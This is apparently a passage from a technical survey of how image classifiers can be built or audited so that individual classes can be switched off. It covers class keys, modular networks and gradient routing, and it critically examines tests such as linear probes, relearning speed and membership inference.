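
Blocking parts of a finished network relies on whatever the network happened to learn. An owner who expects to switch classes off can instead prepare for it during training. The network can receive an extra input listing the classes it may recognise, training can push each class to use its own filters, or training can confine what the network learns about a class to units chosen in advance.

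### Class keys in a vision transformer

In *NOVO*, Roy, Dasgupta and colleagues (2025) built a vision transformer that recognises a class only while it receives that class's key, a learned vector unrelated to the keys used in attention. Withdrawing a class's key requires no images or further training.

On CIFAR-10, a training step works as follows.

1. Draw a batch of images. Suppose it contains only planes, frogs and ships. These three classes go on a "retain" list. The seven absent classes go on a "forget" list, where they stand in for classes that someone may later want to remove.
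2. Change the lists at random, by moving some of the present classes to the forget list and some of the absent ones to the retain list. "Plane" may now be on the forget list although the batch contains planes.
3. Write each list as ten ones and zeros, and let a small network turn it into a prompt, an extra token as in Prompt-CAM. The first layer of this small network adds up one learned vector for each class marked 1. These vectors are the keys.
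4. Insert both prompts next to the class token in every layer of the transformer. The final classifier reads the two prompts as well as the class token.
5. Update all the weights, including the transformer's own.

The loss has three terms:

$$L = \beta L_{CE} + \gamma L_U + \tau L_I$$

$L_{CE}$ is the cross-entropy on images whose class is on the retain list. $L_U$ pushes the logits of all classes on the forget list towards the same small value. $L_I$ is one divided by the cross-entropy on images whose class is on the forget list, so it shrinks as the network's predictions on those images get worse.

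Without the random changes in step 2, every training image has its own class on the retain list, so the network can ignore the keys. Roy and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-100 without these changes, and after they withdrew ten keys, it still classified 88.6% of the images in those ten classes correctly. This fell to 0.9% when training moved present classes to the forget list, even without adding absent ones to the retain list. On Tiny ImageNet, including $L_I$ reduced accuracy on 20 withdrawn classes from 21.5% to 0%.

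Training can't cover every combination of classes, since 100 classes allow more than $10^{30}$ different retain lists. The network has to generalise to lists it has never received, and the results suggest that it does. All of these come from ViT-B/16:

| Dataset | Ordinary network | With all keys | Keys withdrawn | Remaining classes | Withdrawn classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 98.8% | 97.9% | 1 of 10 | 97.9% | 0.0% |
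| CIFAR-10 | 98.8% | 97.9% | 8 of 10 | 99.6% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 90.9% | 91.8% | 10 of 100 | 91.8% | 0.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 90.9% | 91.8% | 80 of 100 | 96.6% | 0.0% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 85.8% | 84.8% | 20 of 200 | 84.6% | 0.0% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 85.8% | 84.8% | 160 of 200 | 88.2% | 0.0% |

The preparation lowered accuracy by about one percentage point on two datasets and raised it by about one on the third. Accuracy tends to rise as more keys are removed, because fewer classes remain. Blocking many classes at once works much worse when it is done after training. When Roy and colleagues used selective synaptic dampening to remove 80 classes of CIFAR-100, the network still correctly classified 90.8% of the images in those classes. They also withdrew 50 randomly chosen classes of CIFAR-100, in three different draws. Accuracy on the other 50 averaged 94.1%, compared with 94.5% for networks retrained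 without the withdrawn classes.

### How much a withdrawn key removes

Roy and colleagues argue that merely deleting a class's logit leaves the network's knowledge of the class in place. They support this with a membership inference attack, which uses a network's outputs to guess whether an image was in its training set. On CIFAR-100, the attack's average score for the forgotten class was 97 after they deleted the class's output weights from an ordinary network, and 2.1 after they withdrew a key.

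A network retrained without the class scored 7.2. If retraining is the standard, a score below 7.2 doesn't indicate better forgetting. The attack also seems to depend on how evenly the output probabilities are spread, and the training losses directly shape the outputs for forgotten classes. A low score is therefore weak evidence of what the inner layers still contain.

Another experiment by Roy and colleagues suggests that withdrawing a key suppresses an answer more than it removes knowledge. They trained a network on the 20 superclasses of CIFAR-100, with a key for each of the 100 original classes, and withdrew single keys, such as the one for lamps. A network retrained without the images of the chosen class still put 54.3% of them in the right superclass, presumably because lamps resemble other electrical devices. With the key withdrawn instead, the figure was 14.4%. A network that had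 only lost what it learned from lamps should behave like the retrained one, though Roy and colleagues count the lower figure as more forgetting.

Roy and colleagues also plotted the network's features before and after withdrawing the key for the superclass "vehicles 1". Afterwards, the features of "vehicles 1" images merged with those of "vehicles 2" images, and the network assigned about 82% of the "vehicles 1" images to "vehicles 2". However, the plotted features came from the forget prompt, which receives the list of withdrawn classes directly. The class token and the patches may still separate the two classes, and they did not train a new classifier on those features to check.

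They call withdrawal irreversible. That can be true only if the owner deletes the key from every copy of the network, since anyone who still has the key can put the class back on the retain list. They did not test whether a little training could recreate a deleted key.

*Pre-Forgettable Models* (Hendrix, Carnemolla and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar design but keeps the pretrained transformer frozen. Each class has its own prompt. During training, the network receives the prompt for the image's class and randomly chosen prompts for other classes, in random order. When the prompt for the image's class is missing, a second loss term pushes the output towards equal probabilities for all classes. After training, removing a prompt switches its class off. On three sets of medical images, accuracy on removed classes fell to near chance.

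Freezing the transformer reduces the computation needed for training, but Roy and colleagues point out that anyone who has the frozen transformer can extract features that still distinguish the removed classes. When they ran their own jointly trained network without prompts, the features of different classes tended to overlap.

*Models Designed to Forget* (Laguna, da Silva Gonçalves et al., 2026) gives each training image its own key, so that the owner can delete individual images instead of classes.

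### Cutting a trained network into modules

Software engineers build programs from modules that they can reuse or replace separately. Some have tried to build classifiers the same way, with one module per class, so that they can switch a class off by leaving out its module.

In *Decomposing Convolutional Neural Networks into Reusable and Replaceable Modules*, Pan and Rajan (2021) cut modules out of ordinary trained ResNets. To make a "plane" module, they run training images of planes through the network and discard every neuron that is never active. In convolutional layers, they discard inactive positions in the activation maps, because a filter uses the same weights at every position. What remains would classify any picture as a plane. They therefore run an equal number of images from other classes and restore some of the discarded parts. Finally, they merge the outputs for all other classes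 into one, so the module outputs only "plane" or "not plane". To classify an image, they run all the modules and combine their outputs by a vote.

Across nine combinations of network and dataset, the combined modules were on average 1.77 percentage points less accurate than the original network. The largest drop was for a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10, from 85.3% to 78.6%. The modules were also large, keeping roughly two-thirds of the network on average. Pan and Rajan measured this with the Jaccard index, the number of elements shared by a module and the full network divided by the number found in either. The average was 0.63.

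Pan and Rajan take one example from Google Photos, which once labelled a Black woman as a gorilla. Google responded by suppressing the label. Pan and Rajan trained a network with 202 classes, including "person" and "gorilla", and split it into modules that together reached 26.0% accuracy. Leaving out the gorilla module lowered this to 24.0%, while replacing it with one from a better-trained network raised it to 27.2%. If the test set has equally many images of each class, missing every gorilla would lower accuracy by only half a point, and Pan and Rajan don't explain the rest of the drop. They acknowledge that leaving the module out does not correct the underlying error. They also report only overall accuracy, so it is unclear whether any of their remedies reduced the number of people labelled as gorillas.

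Kingetsu, Kobayashi and Suzuki (2021), in *Neural Network Module Decomposition and Recomposition*, also start from a trained network, but they learn which weights each module should keep. They freeze the network and give every weight a score for each class. A module keeps only the highest-scoring weights, for example the top 10%, and sets the others to zero. This pattern of kept and removed weights is called a supermask. An extra layer turns the network's logits into a yes-or-no answer for the class.

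An additional loss term pulls each module's scores towards the average over all modules, so that different classes use the same weights. This keeps combined networks small. In a small network for MNIST, two modules together needed 12.2% of the weights with this term and 17.5% without it. A class can still be left out, because each supermask runs separately, but removing its module deletes few weights because other modules share them.

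Kingetsu and colleagues also tested each MNIST module on every digit. The modules scored above 90% on their own digits and about 45% on the others, which they take as evidence that a module retains only the ability to recognise its own class. But any good detector of a single digit would score about 45% on the others, even if its inner layers still distinguished them perfectly well. Suppose the module for 3 has to separate 4s from an equal number of other digits. It wrongly rejects all the 4s and correctly rejects the other digits except the 3s, which make up a ninth of them. Its accuracy is therefore 50% × 8/9, or about 44%.

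### Training the modules apart

*Modularizing while Training* (Qi, Sun and colleagues, 2023) argues that modules cut from an ordinary network inevitably overlap, because ordinary training does nothing to keep classes apart. The method adds a small layer to each convolutional layer to produce one gate per filter for each image. Unlike the Class-Specific Gate, which needs the true label, these gates depend only on the layer's input, so they also work on new images.

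Two loss terms compare the gates of different images using the cosine, which is 1 if the gates are open in the same proportions and 0 if no filter is open for both images:

$$O = L_{ce} + \alpha\,(1 - \text{average cosine within classes}) + \beta\,(\text{average cosine between classes})$$

Suppose two plane images both open the gates of filters 1 and 2, while a frog image opens those of filters 2 and 3. The gate vectors of the two planes have a cosine of 1, which is the first term's target. Those of a plane and the frog have a cosine of 0.5, which the second term pushes towards 0. After training, the module for a class consists of the filters whose gates are open for more than 90% of that class's training images.

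In tests with two small networks on two datasets, the modules kept an average of 14.6% of the filters, compared with 56.8% for CNNSplitter, which splits networks after they are trained. Accuracy was 91.5%, 1.1 points lower than with ordinary training, and training took twice as long.

To recombine these modules for a chosen set of classes, Qi and colleagues keep every filter that belongs to at least one of those classes' modules, add a new output layer and train the result for a few epochs. With VGG16 and ResNet18, this kept on average 34% of the filters for two classes, 64% for five and 83% for all ten. Switching off one class in ten would therefore remove very few filters.

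Ngo, Hassan and colleagues (2024), in *DNN Modularization via Activation-Driven Training*, present MODA, a method that uses no gates. It applies the same two comparisons directly to the activations of each layer, including fully connected layers, which Qi and colleagues do not split. A third term penalises the total activation, so that units contributing little to a class become inactive. A unit joins a module if it is active for at least 90% of the class's training images. Training took about 33% longer than usual.

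The table shows some of the results. Module size is the share of the network's weights in one module, and overlap is the share that two modules have in common.

| Network | Dataset | Standard accuracy | Accuracy with MODA | Module size | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | CIFAR-10 | 92.6% | 91.9% | 2.7% | 1.4% |
| VGG16 | CIFAR-100 | 69.5% | 70.1% | 5.9% | 3.4% |
| VGG16 | 100 ImageNet classes | 85.1% | 85.6% | 8.8% | 7.7% |
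| ResNet18 | CIFAR-10 | 93.4% | 90.9% | 8.1% | 5.5% |
| ResNet18 | CIFAR-100 | 72.8% | 70.8% | 22.7% | 14.6% |
| ResNet18 | 100 ImageNet classes | 85.6% | 85.3% | 98.2% | 97.4% |
| ResNet18 | 100 dog breeds | 78.2% | 78.5% | 99.1% | 99.1% |

On CIFAR-10, VGG16 divides well into class modules. Two modules share more than 99% of the weights in each of the first three convolutional layers but less than 0.15% in the last three, so the classes use the same filters in the early layers and different ones in the late layers. Even here, an average module shares about half its weights with any one other module. Removing it and keeping the other nine would delete at most about 1.3% of the network.

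In the last two rows, the method hardly divides the network, because each module is nearly the whole ResNet18. Leaving one out would remove almost nothing. The rule for adding filters to a module may be part of the reason. A filter counts as active if its map is above zero anywhere, and larger images give it many more positions to respond at. The small VGG16 modules for ImageNet classes are also less impressive than they look. The convolutional layers hold only about 11% of the weights in that version of the network, so a module of 8.8% could include most of the filters. *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks* (2026) examines whether networks decompose into modules in a deeper sense.

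MODA's clearest advantage is that its modules work together without retraining. Ngo and colleagues combined VGG16 modules into networks for many subsets of the CIFAR-10 classes. These networks averaged 94.5% accuracy, compared with 95.2% for the full standard network. Networks built by Qi and colleagues' method reached only 47.9%, but Ngo and colleagues left out the retraining that method requires. Some of their other comparisons may also be unfair to Qi and colleagues' method. On one dataset, the method's accuracy with MobileNet averaged 33% with a standard deviation of 35 points, which suggests that some training runs failed altogether.

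In all these tests, the rebuilt network has no output for a class that was left out, so it can't predict that class even if its filters still detect it. The results show how well the network still recognizes the remaining classes, but not whether its filters have stopped detecting the omitted one.

*Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) describes a method in which modules don't have to correspond to classes. It divides a layer into blocks before training, and the network learns without class labels which block should handle which image.

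### Routing gradients to chosen units

In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) decide before training which units will hold which classes. They therefore don't have to search for the units afterwards, as they would if they were blocking parts of a finished network.

Training changes a network's weights by passing gradients backwards from the loss. Gradient routing multiplies the gradients by a mask that depends on the image's label. If $h$ is a unit's activation and $m$ is its mask, the network uses

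$$h' = m\,h + (1-m)\,\mathrm{sg}(h)$$

where $\mathrm{sg}(h)$ has the same value as $h$ but lets no gradient through. The result $h'$ always equals $h$, so the network computes exactly what it would have computed without the mask. If $m$ is 0, though, the image can't change the weights through that unit.

Cloud and colleagues tested this on MNIST with an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a short code, here 32 numbers, and rebuilds the image from it. Gradients from digits 0 to 4 could pass only through the first 16 numbers, and gradients from digits 5 to 9 only through the last 16. Two penalties kept the numbers small and the two halves uncorrelated.

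To find out what the last 16 numbers contained, they trained a separate decoder to rebuild images from those numbers alone. Over 20 runs, its average error per pixel was 0.08 for digits 5 to 9 and 0.32 for digits 0 to 4, for which it produced nearly the same picture every time. With the penalties but no routing, the error was 0.13 for both groups.

Without the penalties, routing did not separate the digits. Cloud and colleagues also trained an autoencoder on digits 5 to 9 only, with neither routing nor penalties, and its code was just as good for digits 0 to 4, which it had never seen. Similarly, Cai, Kim and Joo (2026), in *Forgotten but Recognizable*, report that even after a classifier was retrained without a class, a new linear classifier could still recognise that class from the network's features. Units can therefore carry information about a class even if they were never trained on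 its images. The penalties help by discouraging units from carrying information that their own digits don't need.

Much of the separation may come from the penalties. An autoencoder trained only on digits 5 to 9, with a penalty on the size of the numbers in its code but no routing, had errors of 0.11 for those digits and 0.27 for the others. Routing also lets one network handle all ten digits. Cloud and colleagues were able to split the code into ten parts, one per digit.

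They then trained a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100 and routed 50 classes to each half of the channels in its last convolutional layer. The classes separated clearly, but overall accuracy fell significantly, and brief checks suggested that the routing caused the drop. In these image experiments, they tested where the information was but did not switch off either half to see how well the network still recognized the other half's classes.

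### What the designs require

The table compares what the owner has to decide before training, how a class goes off and where the switch acts.

| Design | Fixed before training | Switching a class off | Where the switch acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roy and colleagues | List of classes, with a key for each | Move the class to the forget list | Added input |
| Hendrix and colleagues | Pretrained transformer, with a prompt for each class | Remove the prompt | Added input |
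| Pan and Rajan | Nothing | Leave out the module | Neurons and positions in activation maps |
| Kingetsu and colleagues | Nothing | Leave out the supermask | Single weights |
| Qi and colleagues | Gates and two loss terms | Rebuild without the module, then retrain briefly | Filters |
| Ngo and colleagues | Three loss terms | Rebuild without the module | Filters and neurons |
| Cloud and colleagues | Which units each class may change | Set those units to zero | Chosen units |

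Adding a class is harder than removing one in most of these designs. Roy and colleagues train the keys and the transformer together, so a new class would probably mean training the whole network again. Hendrix and colleagues argue that adding a class to their design needs few extra resources, because the transformer is frozen and each class needs only one more small prompt. But they also train a classifier and some small adapter layers that all classes share, and changing these for a new class could affect the old ones. In Kingetsu and colleagues' design, computing time grows in proportion to the number of classes, and a new supermask can only select from weights the network learned for its original classes. Gradient routing would need spare or additional units for the new class.

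Ngo and colleagues come closest to testing whether a class can be added. They took a module from a strong network and used it to replace the output for the same class in a weak one. The two networks ran side by side, and a small extra layer, trained for three to five epochs, brought their logits onto the same scale. Accuracy on the class rose by 12 points on average. However, the weak network could already recognize the class, and Ngo and colleagues leave adding new functions to future work.

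None of these designs gives a class its own attention head. Qi and colleagues mention that modules in transformers could be built from heads, but like Ngo and colleagues, they tested only convolutional networks. The class token and the patches attend to the prompts, so changing a prompt can affect every layer for every image, including images of classes that are still switched on. Roy and colleagues found almost no loss on those classes, but their design doesn't rule it out. When modules run separately, as Pan and Rajan's do, leaving one out can't change the others' outputs.

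## Checking what a switch has removed

Deleting a class's logit reduces accuracy on that class to zero but leaves every filter and attention head unchanged. Zero accuracy after any other switch, such as blocking filters or withdrawing a key, is therefore weak evidence that the network has lost what it learned about the class. *Erased, but Not Gone* (Yong, Ong and Chan, 2026) proves more generally that a network can give exactly the same outputs as one retrained without the class and still have different internal features.

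A badly damaged network can also score zero on the target class. When Yong and colleagues tested the UNSIR method, it reduced accuracy on the target class to 0%, but accuracy on the other classes was only 27.6%. In Tai and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-10, all eight procedures removed the target class completely, while accuracy on the other classes ranged from 41.7% to 94.7%.

A switch aimed at filters can suppress a class mainly through changes to the final layer. UnAct weakens both the weights that produce a channel and the weights that lead from it to the logits. When Muizz and colleagues applied only the second change on CIFAR-10, accuracy on the target class still fell to 0.6%, although the features were unchanged. On CIFAR-100, the same experiment left target-class accuracy at 41.4%, so the changes to the filters mattered there.

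Logit deletion is a demanding baseline because, as in the toy network, it can't lower the accuracy of any remaining class. The network may also start to classify correctly some pictures that it used to mistake for planes. But deletion only works for a class that has its own logit. A network trained on the 20 superclasses of CIFAR-100 has no logit for lamps, so its owner can't switch off lamps this way.

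### Accuracy for every class

The first check is a table of each class's accuracy before and after the switch. In a good result, the target class's accuracy falls to about zero and the other classes' accuracies change no more than they would after logit deletion. In a bad result, a few related classes lose a lot of accuracy while the average hardly changes.

Averages over several target classes can mislead in the same way. Muizz and colleagues used selective synaptic dampening to switch off five CIFAR-10 classes, one at a time, in a ViT-B/16:

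| Class switched off | Accuracy on that class | Average accuracy on the other nine |
|---|---|---|
| Plane | 43.2% | 98.1% |
| Bird | 1.6% | 98.2% |
| Cat | 23.1% | 96.1% |
| Dog | 2.9% | 92.5% |
| Ship | 0.0% | 9.6% |

Average accuracy is 14.2% on the target class and 78.9% on the rest, but these averages don't describe any of the five cases well. The method worked well for birds, left many planes recognisable, and made the network unusable when the target was ships. Removing class A can also reduce accuracy on class B more than removing B reduces accuracy on A, so each class that the owner may want to switch off needs its own table.

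Small differences in such a table can be noise, since CIFAR-100 has only 100 test images per class. Counting the images whose predicted class changed also helps, because accuracy stays the same when one prediction becomes wrong and another becomes right.

### Where the blocked images go

An ordinary classifier has no "none of these" output, so it assigns pictures of the blocked class to other classes. Suppose a test set has 1,000 pictures per class and the network now labels every plane a ship. If it still recognises 950 of the 1,000 ships, its accuracy on ships is 95%, but more than half of its "ship" labels are wrong. The second check is therefore to list the classes the network now assigns to the blocked images.

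A network with a class switched off is usually compared with one retrained without that class. On CIFAR-10, logit deletion matched the retrained network's predictions for 62% of the target images, selective synaptic dampening for 65.5% and UnAct for 31%. On CIFAR-100, Muizz and colleagues found matches of 45.0% for logit deletion, 39.6% for selective synaptic dampening and 27.8% for UnAct. They attribute UnAct's low agreement to its weakening channels without changing batch normalisation's stored averages.

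The 62% agreement is hard to judge without knowing how often two retrained networks agree with each other. Training two from different random seeds would measure that rate, which is the ceiling. For some uses, the class that blocked images are now assigned to matters more than agreement with a retrained network. If the classes trigger different actions, the owner needs to know which action the blocked images will now trigger.

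### A linear probe on internal features

A linear probe is a newly trained linear classifier, usually applied to the features just before the final layer. Its accuracy on new images shows whether, for example, those features still distinguish planes from other classes even if the network never outputs "plane".

Muizz and colleagues scored their probes by AUROC, the probability that a random image of the target class gets a higher score than a random image of another class. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. On CIFAR-100, logit deletion, selective synaptic dampening and UnAct all failed to remove the class from the features. The original network scored 0.981. The score was the same after logit deletion, which doesn't change the features, and it was 0.979 after selective synaptic dampening and 0.985 after UnAct.

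The network retrained without the class had a probe score of 0.956, only 0.025 away from the score of the network trained on it, which leaves little room to rank methods. A high probe score shows that the network's features can be used to recognise the class. It shows that the network still holds something learned from the class's own images only if it exceeds the scores of retrained networks by more than those scores differ among themselves.

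A low probe score is evidence of removal only if the probe is strong enough to detect what remains. Cai and colleagues also trained a small nonlinear network as a probe, and for three unlearning methods it recovered more of the forgotten classes than their standard probe did. With their own method, ERASE, the standard probe's accuracy on the forgotten classes stayed near zero, but it could still identify these classes from the retrained network's features. In an example with three-dimensional shapes, the training shapes with features closest to those of a piano were all pianos for the retrained network, while none were for ERASE. Erasing a class from the features therefore seems possible, but it removes more than retraining does.

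Probes usually read the last layer's features, but a class may survive in earlier layers. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) tests the middle layers of networks produced by 12 unlearning methods. It uses a sparse autoencoder to find the features specific to a class in the original network, then copies their values into the same layer of the unlearned network. If the unlearned network then predicts the class again, the paper counts the class as suppressed rather than deleted. Because the restored features come from the original network, this result mainly shows that the later layers can still use them. It doesn't show whether the earlier layers still detect the class.

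### How quickly the class comes back

A probe is typically trained on hundreds or thousands of labelled images, enough to build a new detector from general features. Relearning tests allow only a few images or training steps, which makes building a new detector harder. Muizz and colleagues trained each network further on five images of the forgotten class, mixed with images of other classes. The table shows accuracy on the forgotten class after ten training steps.

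| Dataset | Retrained network | Selective synaptic dampening | UnAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.0% | 68.1% | 36.8% |
| CIFAR-20 | 0.0% | 41.3% | 33.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 1.2% | 40.2% | 83.6% |

Relearning speed separates the networks far better than the probe does. The retrained network learned almost nothing in ten steps, so the others must have kept something specific to the class. After five steps in a ViT-B/16, accuracy on the target class was 87.3% with UnAct, 33.6% with selective synaptic dampening and 0% with retraining. A network passes if it relearns the class about as slowly as the retrained one.

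The result depends on how the test is run. When Muizz and colleagues used a single image per step, the training itself damaged the retrained network. Its accuracy on the other CIFAR-100 classes fell to 4.4% after 50 steps, and they drew no conclusion from that setting. Yong and colleagues also used five images but counted the passes needed to reach 90% accuracy on the forgotten CIFAR-10 class. Networks treated with selective synaptic dampening needed 25 to 35 passes. Seven of ten retrained networks reached 90%, and these needed 44 to 48 passes, so the gap was much smaller than in the other study.

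The result has to include accuracy on the remaining classes. After a method called SCRUB, the network reached 90% accuracy on the forgotten class in only four or five passes, but by then it got every other class wrong, so it may have learned to give the same answer for everything. After selective synaptic dampening, accuracy on the other classes was still about 80% when the network could recognize the forgotten class again.

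Yong and colleagues also measured how similar each network's features on the forgotten images were to those of retrained networks, on a scale from 0 to 1. A retrained network held back for comparison scored 0.80, and an unlearning method called Amnesiac scored 0.09. Yet Amnesiac was the only method in their relearning test whose forgotten class did not come back in any of three runs. A low score is a sign that a method did not imitate retraining, but it doesn't show that the class is easy to recover.

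### Relearning without any images

*Source-Free Class Relearning* recovers forgotten classes without any images. It passes random feature vectors through the final layer. Vectors that the layer assigns to a remaining class with high confidence keep that label, and those with low-confidence predictions are labelled as the forgotten class. The test then retrains only the final layer on these artificial examples. It works if the layer also gives low-confidence predictions for real images of the forgotten class, which it tends to do.

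The study tested ten unlearning methods, all of which work by further training. The table gives a ResNet-18's average accuracy on the forgotten class after relearning, for four of the methods and the retrained network. Before relearning, the average was below 4% for all of them.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained without the class | 32.7% | 46.7% | 39.4% |
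| Further training on the other classes | 32.0% | 33.5% | 37.8% |
| SCRUB | 33.2% | 75.0% | 35.8% |
| DELETE | 95.2% | 61.4% | 33.8% |
| Bad Teacher | 96.2% | 97.1% | 44.2% |

The first row shows that the final layer of a network that never saw the class can learn to recognise a third of its CIFAR-10 images from random vectors, so recovering a third does not show that a method left part of the class behind. On CIFAR-10, recovery was clearly higher than this for DELETE and Bad Teacher, but not for SCRUB. On Tiny ImageNet, eight of the ten methods were no easier to reverse, on average, than retraining. Recovery also lowered the retrained network's accuracy on the other CIFAR-100 classes from 80.2% to 72.6%.

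The study's headline scores use the class that is easiest to recover for each method, which suits an audit but makes a typical class look easier to recover than it is. The test also needs access to the weights, so someone who can only submit images and see the predictions can't run it.

### Membership inference

Membership inference attacks, like the one used earlier on withdrawn keys, work because networks tend to make more confident predictions on images they were trained on. Muizz and colleagues trained a simple classifier to separate training images from test images by the entropy of the network's output, which is low when the prediction is confident. They then counted how many of the forgotten class's training images the classifier labelled as training images.

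On CIFAR-10, the attack flagged 90.4% of these images as training data in the original network and 30.4% in networks retrained without them, where every flag is a false alarm. After UnAct or selective synaptic dampening, it flagged less than 1%. A network passes if its rate is close to that of the retrained networks, since a much lower rate may only reflect unusual uncertainty about these images.

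The attack's score can be very low even when the network still recognizes some images of the target class. In Roy and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-100, Bad Teacher lowered the score to 0.1%, well below that of the retrained network, but the network it was applied to still classified 23.4% of the target images correctly.

A better comparison would apply the attack to training images and unused test images of the same forgotten class, to separate memory of individual images from the network's general uncertainty about the class. If the attack flags both sets equally often, it provides no evidence that the network retains information about the training images in particular. If it flags the training images more often, some trace of them remains.

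### Whether a network divides into class modules

A stricter question is whether the whole network can be divided into separate parts for its classes. *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks* sets two conditions for this. The first is that a classifier rebuilt from one component per class must agree with the original near the decision boundaries, where a small change to the image would change the answer. The study approximates these regions with the 20% of images whose two highest logits are closest together. If $B$ is this set, $\hat y$ the original answer and $\hat y'$ the rebuilt network's answer, the condition is

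$$\frac{\text{number of images in } B \text{ with } \hat y' \ne \hat y}{\text{number of images in } B} \le 0.1$$

The second condition is that the components are structurally separate. Any two components may share at most half of the units they use between them, and each component must leave out at least 30% of the original network's units. This prevents ten complete copies of the network from counting as a decomposition. The first condition is still needed to exclude small fragments that give wrong answers.

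To look for such components, the study froze the network's weights and learned which half of the units to keep for each class, using inputs near the boundaries. BERT met both conditions when sorting text into 14 categories. The rebuilt network disagreed with the original on 5.2% of the boundary cases, and no two components overlapped by more than 0.36. BERT failed on a news dataset with four categories, where disagreement was 21.3%. A ResNet-34 and a small vision transformer, DeiT-small, failed on CIFAR-10. Removing whole channels or neurons produced separate components but changed too many answers near the boundaries. Removing individual weights could preserve the answers, but the components then used nearly the same units.

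The study concludes that vision models spread class information over shared features. This fits the filter-class entanglement described at the start, but the evidence for a general difference between language and vision is weak, because the method succeeded on only one of two language tasks and was tested on a single image dataset. The study kept the weights frozen, so its result doesn't cover networks trained to have separate modules, such as Ngo and colleagues' VGG16.

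A network that can't be divided into class modules may still have a good switch for one class. If the owner only wants to block planes, it doesn't matter how much the parts for cats and dogs overlap, and no one needs to rebuild the classifier from ten pieces. Logit deletion, for example, fails the structural condition completely but still blocks the class.

The finding matters more for switches that block filters. If planes and birds share features, removing the plane filters can move the boundary between birds and ships, as it did in the toy network. This damage should appear first in images whose two highest logits are close. Counting how many of those images are classified differently after the switch is a more sensitive test of damage to other classes than average accuracy, and it needs no extra training.

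### Which checks a purpose needs

Running every check is unnecessary for some purposes, and no single reference suits all of them.

| Purpose | Main checks | What to compare with |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding an output | Accuracy for every class, destinations of blocked images | Logit deletion |
| Shrinking a model | Accuracy for every class, size and speed | The same pruning without class scores |
| Honouring a deletion request | Membership inference, relearning, probes | Several networks retrained without the data |
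| Preventing recognition | Strong probes, relearning from few images | Chance, or a network with random weights |

Deleting a class's logit is usually enough to hide that output if users see only the network's final answer. If they receive the scores of all remaining classes, the pattern of scores may still identify the hidden class. The owner can test this by training a probe on those scores.

Someone shrinking a model cares about what the smaller network can do and the resources it needs to run. Zero accuracy on the dropped class doesn't show whether the pruning chose the right filters, since Tai and colleagues' plain pruning also achieved it. If choosing filters by class doesn't give better accuracy at the same size, plain pruning is preferable because it is simpler.

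A deletion request concerns the influence of particular images, so the right standard is a network trained without them. Deleting the class's logit doesn't meet this standard because the weights still depend on the images. Yong and colleagues compare against ten retrained networks, which shows how much retraining varies by chance. They treat a result outside the range of those networks as evidence of a mismatch, but a result inside it does not prove complete forgetting. The network's owner can guarantee removal only by retraining without the images, and even the retrained network may still be able to distinguish the class from others.

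That last possibility is a failure if the aim is to release a network that others can't easily use to identify certain people or objects. The test then has to give the attacker the weights, labelled images and a nonlinear probe, because matching a retrained network isn't enough. Even then, a good result covers only the attacks tried.

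## What class-specific parts explain about a decision

Liang and colleagues gave classes their own filters mainly to make a network's decisions easier to understand. In ResNet-20, the plane logit is a sum of 64 terms, one per filter. If only about six filters respond to planes, those six should supply nearly all of the logit, and they are few enough for a person to inspect. If this explanation is right, the network should stop recognising planes when those filters are removed, and this happened in their gated network. The "dog" channels in ResNet-50 passed a similar test without any special training, and so without the loss of accuracy that training for selectivity can cause.

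A short list of filters should also help to trace errors to filters that two classes share, but the largest contribution isn't always the cause. Suppose the network mistakes a truck for a car. A wheel filter adds 4 to both logits, a car filter adds 2 to "car" and a truck filter adds 1 to "truck", so "car" wins by 6 to 5. The wheel filter contributes most to the wrong answer, yet without it "car" would still win, by 2 to 1. The answer depends on the difference between the two logits:

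$$S_{\text{car}} - S_{\text{truck}} = \sum_k \left(w_k^{\text{car}} - w_k^{\text{truck}}\right) F_k$$

A shared filter pushes the network towards the wrong class only if its weight to that class is larger than its weight to the correct one. In this example, the mistake comes from the car filter, which responded to a truck. Computing this difference for each misclassified image would test Liang and colleagues' suspicion that shared filters cause such errors.

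### A class label is not a reason

The main objection to explaining decisions with class-specific parts is that a filter for "plane" only repeats the network's answer. Someone who asks why the network called a picture a plane usually wants to know which features of the picture led to the answer, such as the wings, the engines or the blue sky.

A filter that detects wings and a filter that detects the blue sky behind planes could both be labelled "plane filters". But a network that relies on the sky will miss a plane in a hangar and may classify a kite as a plane.

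A part's strong preference for one class explains little about a decision. The plane logit, for example, is at least as specific to planes as any filter, and switching it off removes the class at least as cleanly, but a high plane logit doesn't explain why the classifier called an image a plane.

Six plane filters explain more about a decision than one only if they respond to different features, and nothing in the Class-Specific Gate encourages that. Filters for the same class have correlated weights, which suggests that they detect overlapping features. Zhang, Wu and Zhu's filters for object parts explain more, because "it has a cat's head" is at least part of a reason for answering "cat". A filter's activation map also helps a little by showing where the filter responded. It can show that the filter responded to the plane rather than the sky, but not whether it responded to the plane's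 shape or its colour.

### Explaining "ox" with concepts

An alternative is to describe each neuron by what it responds to, whichever classes it serves. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, do this automatically. For each neuron $k$, their method collects the images that activate it most, about 30 in the ImageNet experiments, and crops each one to the region responsible. A CLIP-type model $F$, which places images and texts with similar meanings close together, turns each crop into a vector. The average of these vectors describes the neuron:

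$$\vartheta_k = \frac{1}{|E_k|}\sum_{x \in E_k} F(x)$$

Here $E_k$ is the set of crops. The match between the neuron and a phrase $t$, such as "curved horns", is

$$s(\vartheta_t, \vartheta_k) - s(\vartheta_\varnothing, \vartheta_k)$$

where $s$ is the cosine between two vectors and $\vartheta_\varnothing$ is the vector for an empty text. A separate calculation traces a prediction backwards through the network to estimate how much each neuron contributed to it.

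Dreyer and colleagues applied this to the class "ox" in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Some of the neurons that contributed most matched valid reasons for the classification, such as "curved horns" and "short, rough fur". Others matched "palm tree", "cart" and "Indian person", because many training pictures of oxen show farmers at work or palms in the background. The person and palm tree neurons matched no phrase on the first list, so the researchers had to find them by inspecting the unmatched neurons.

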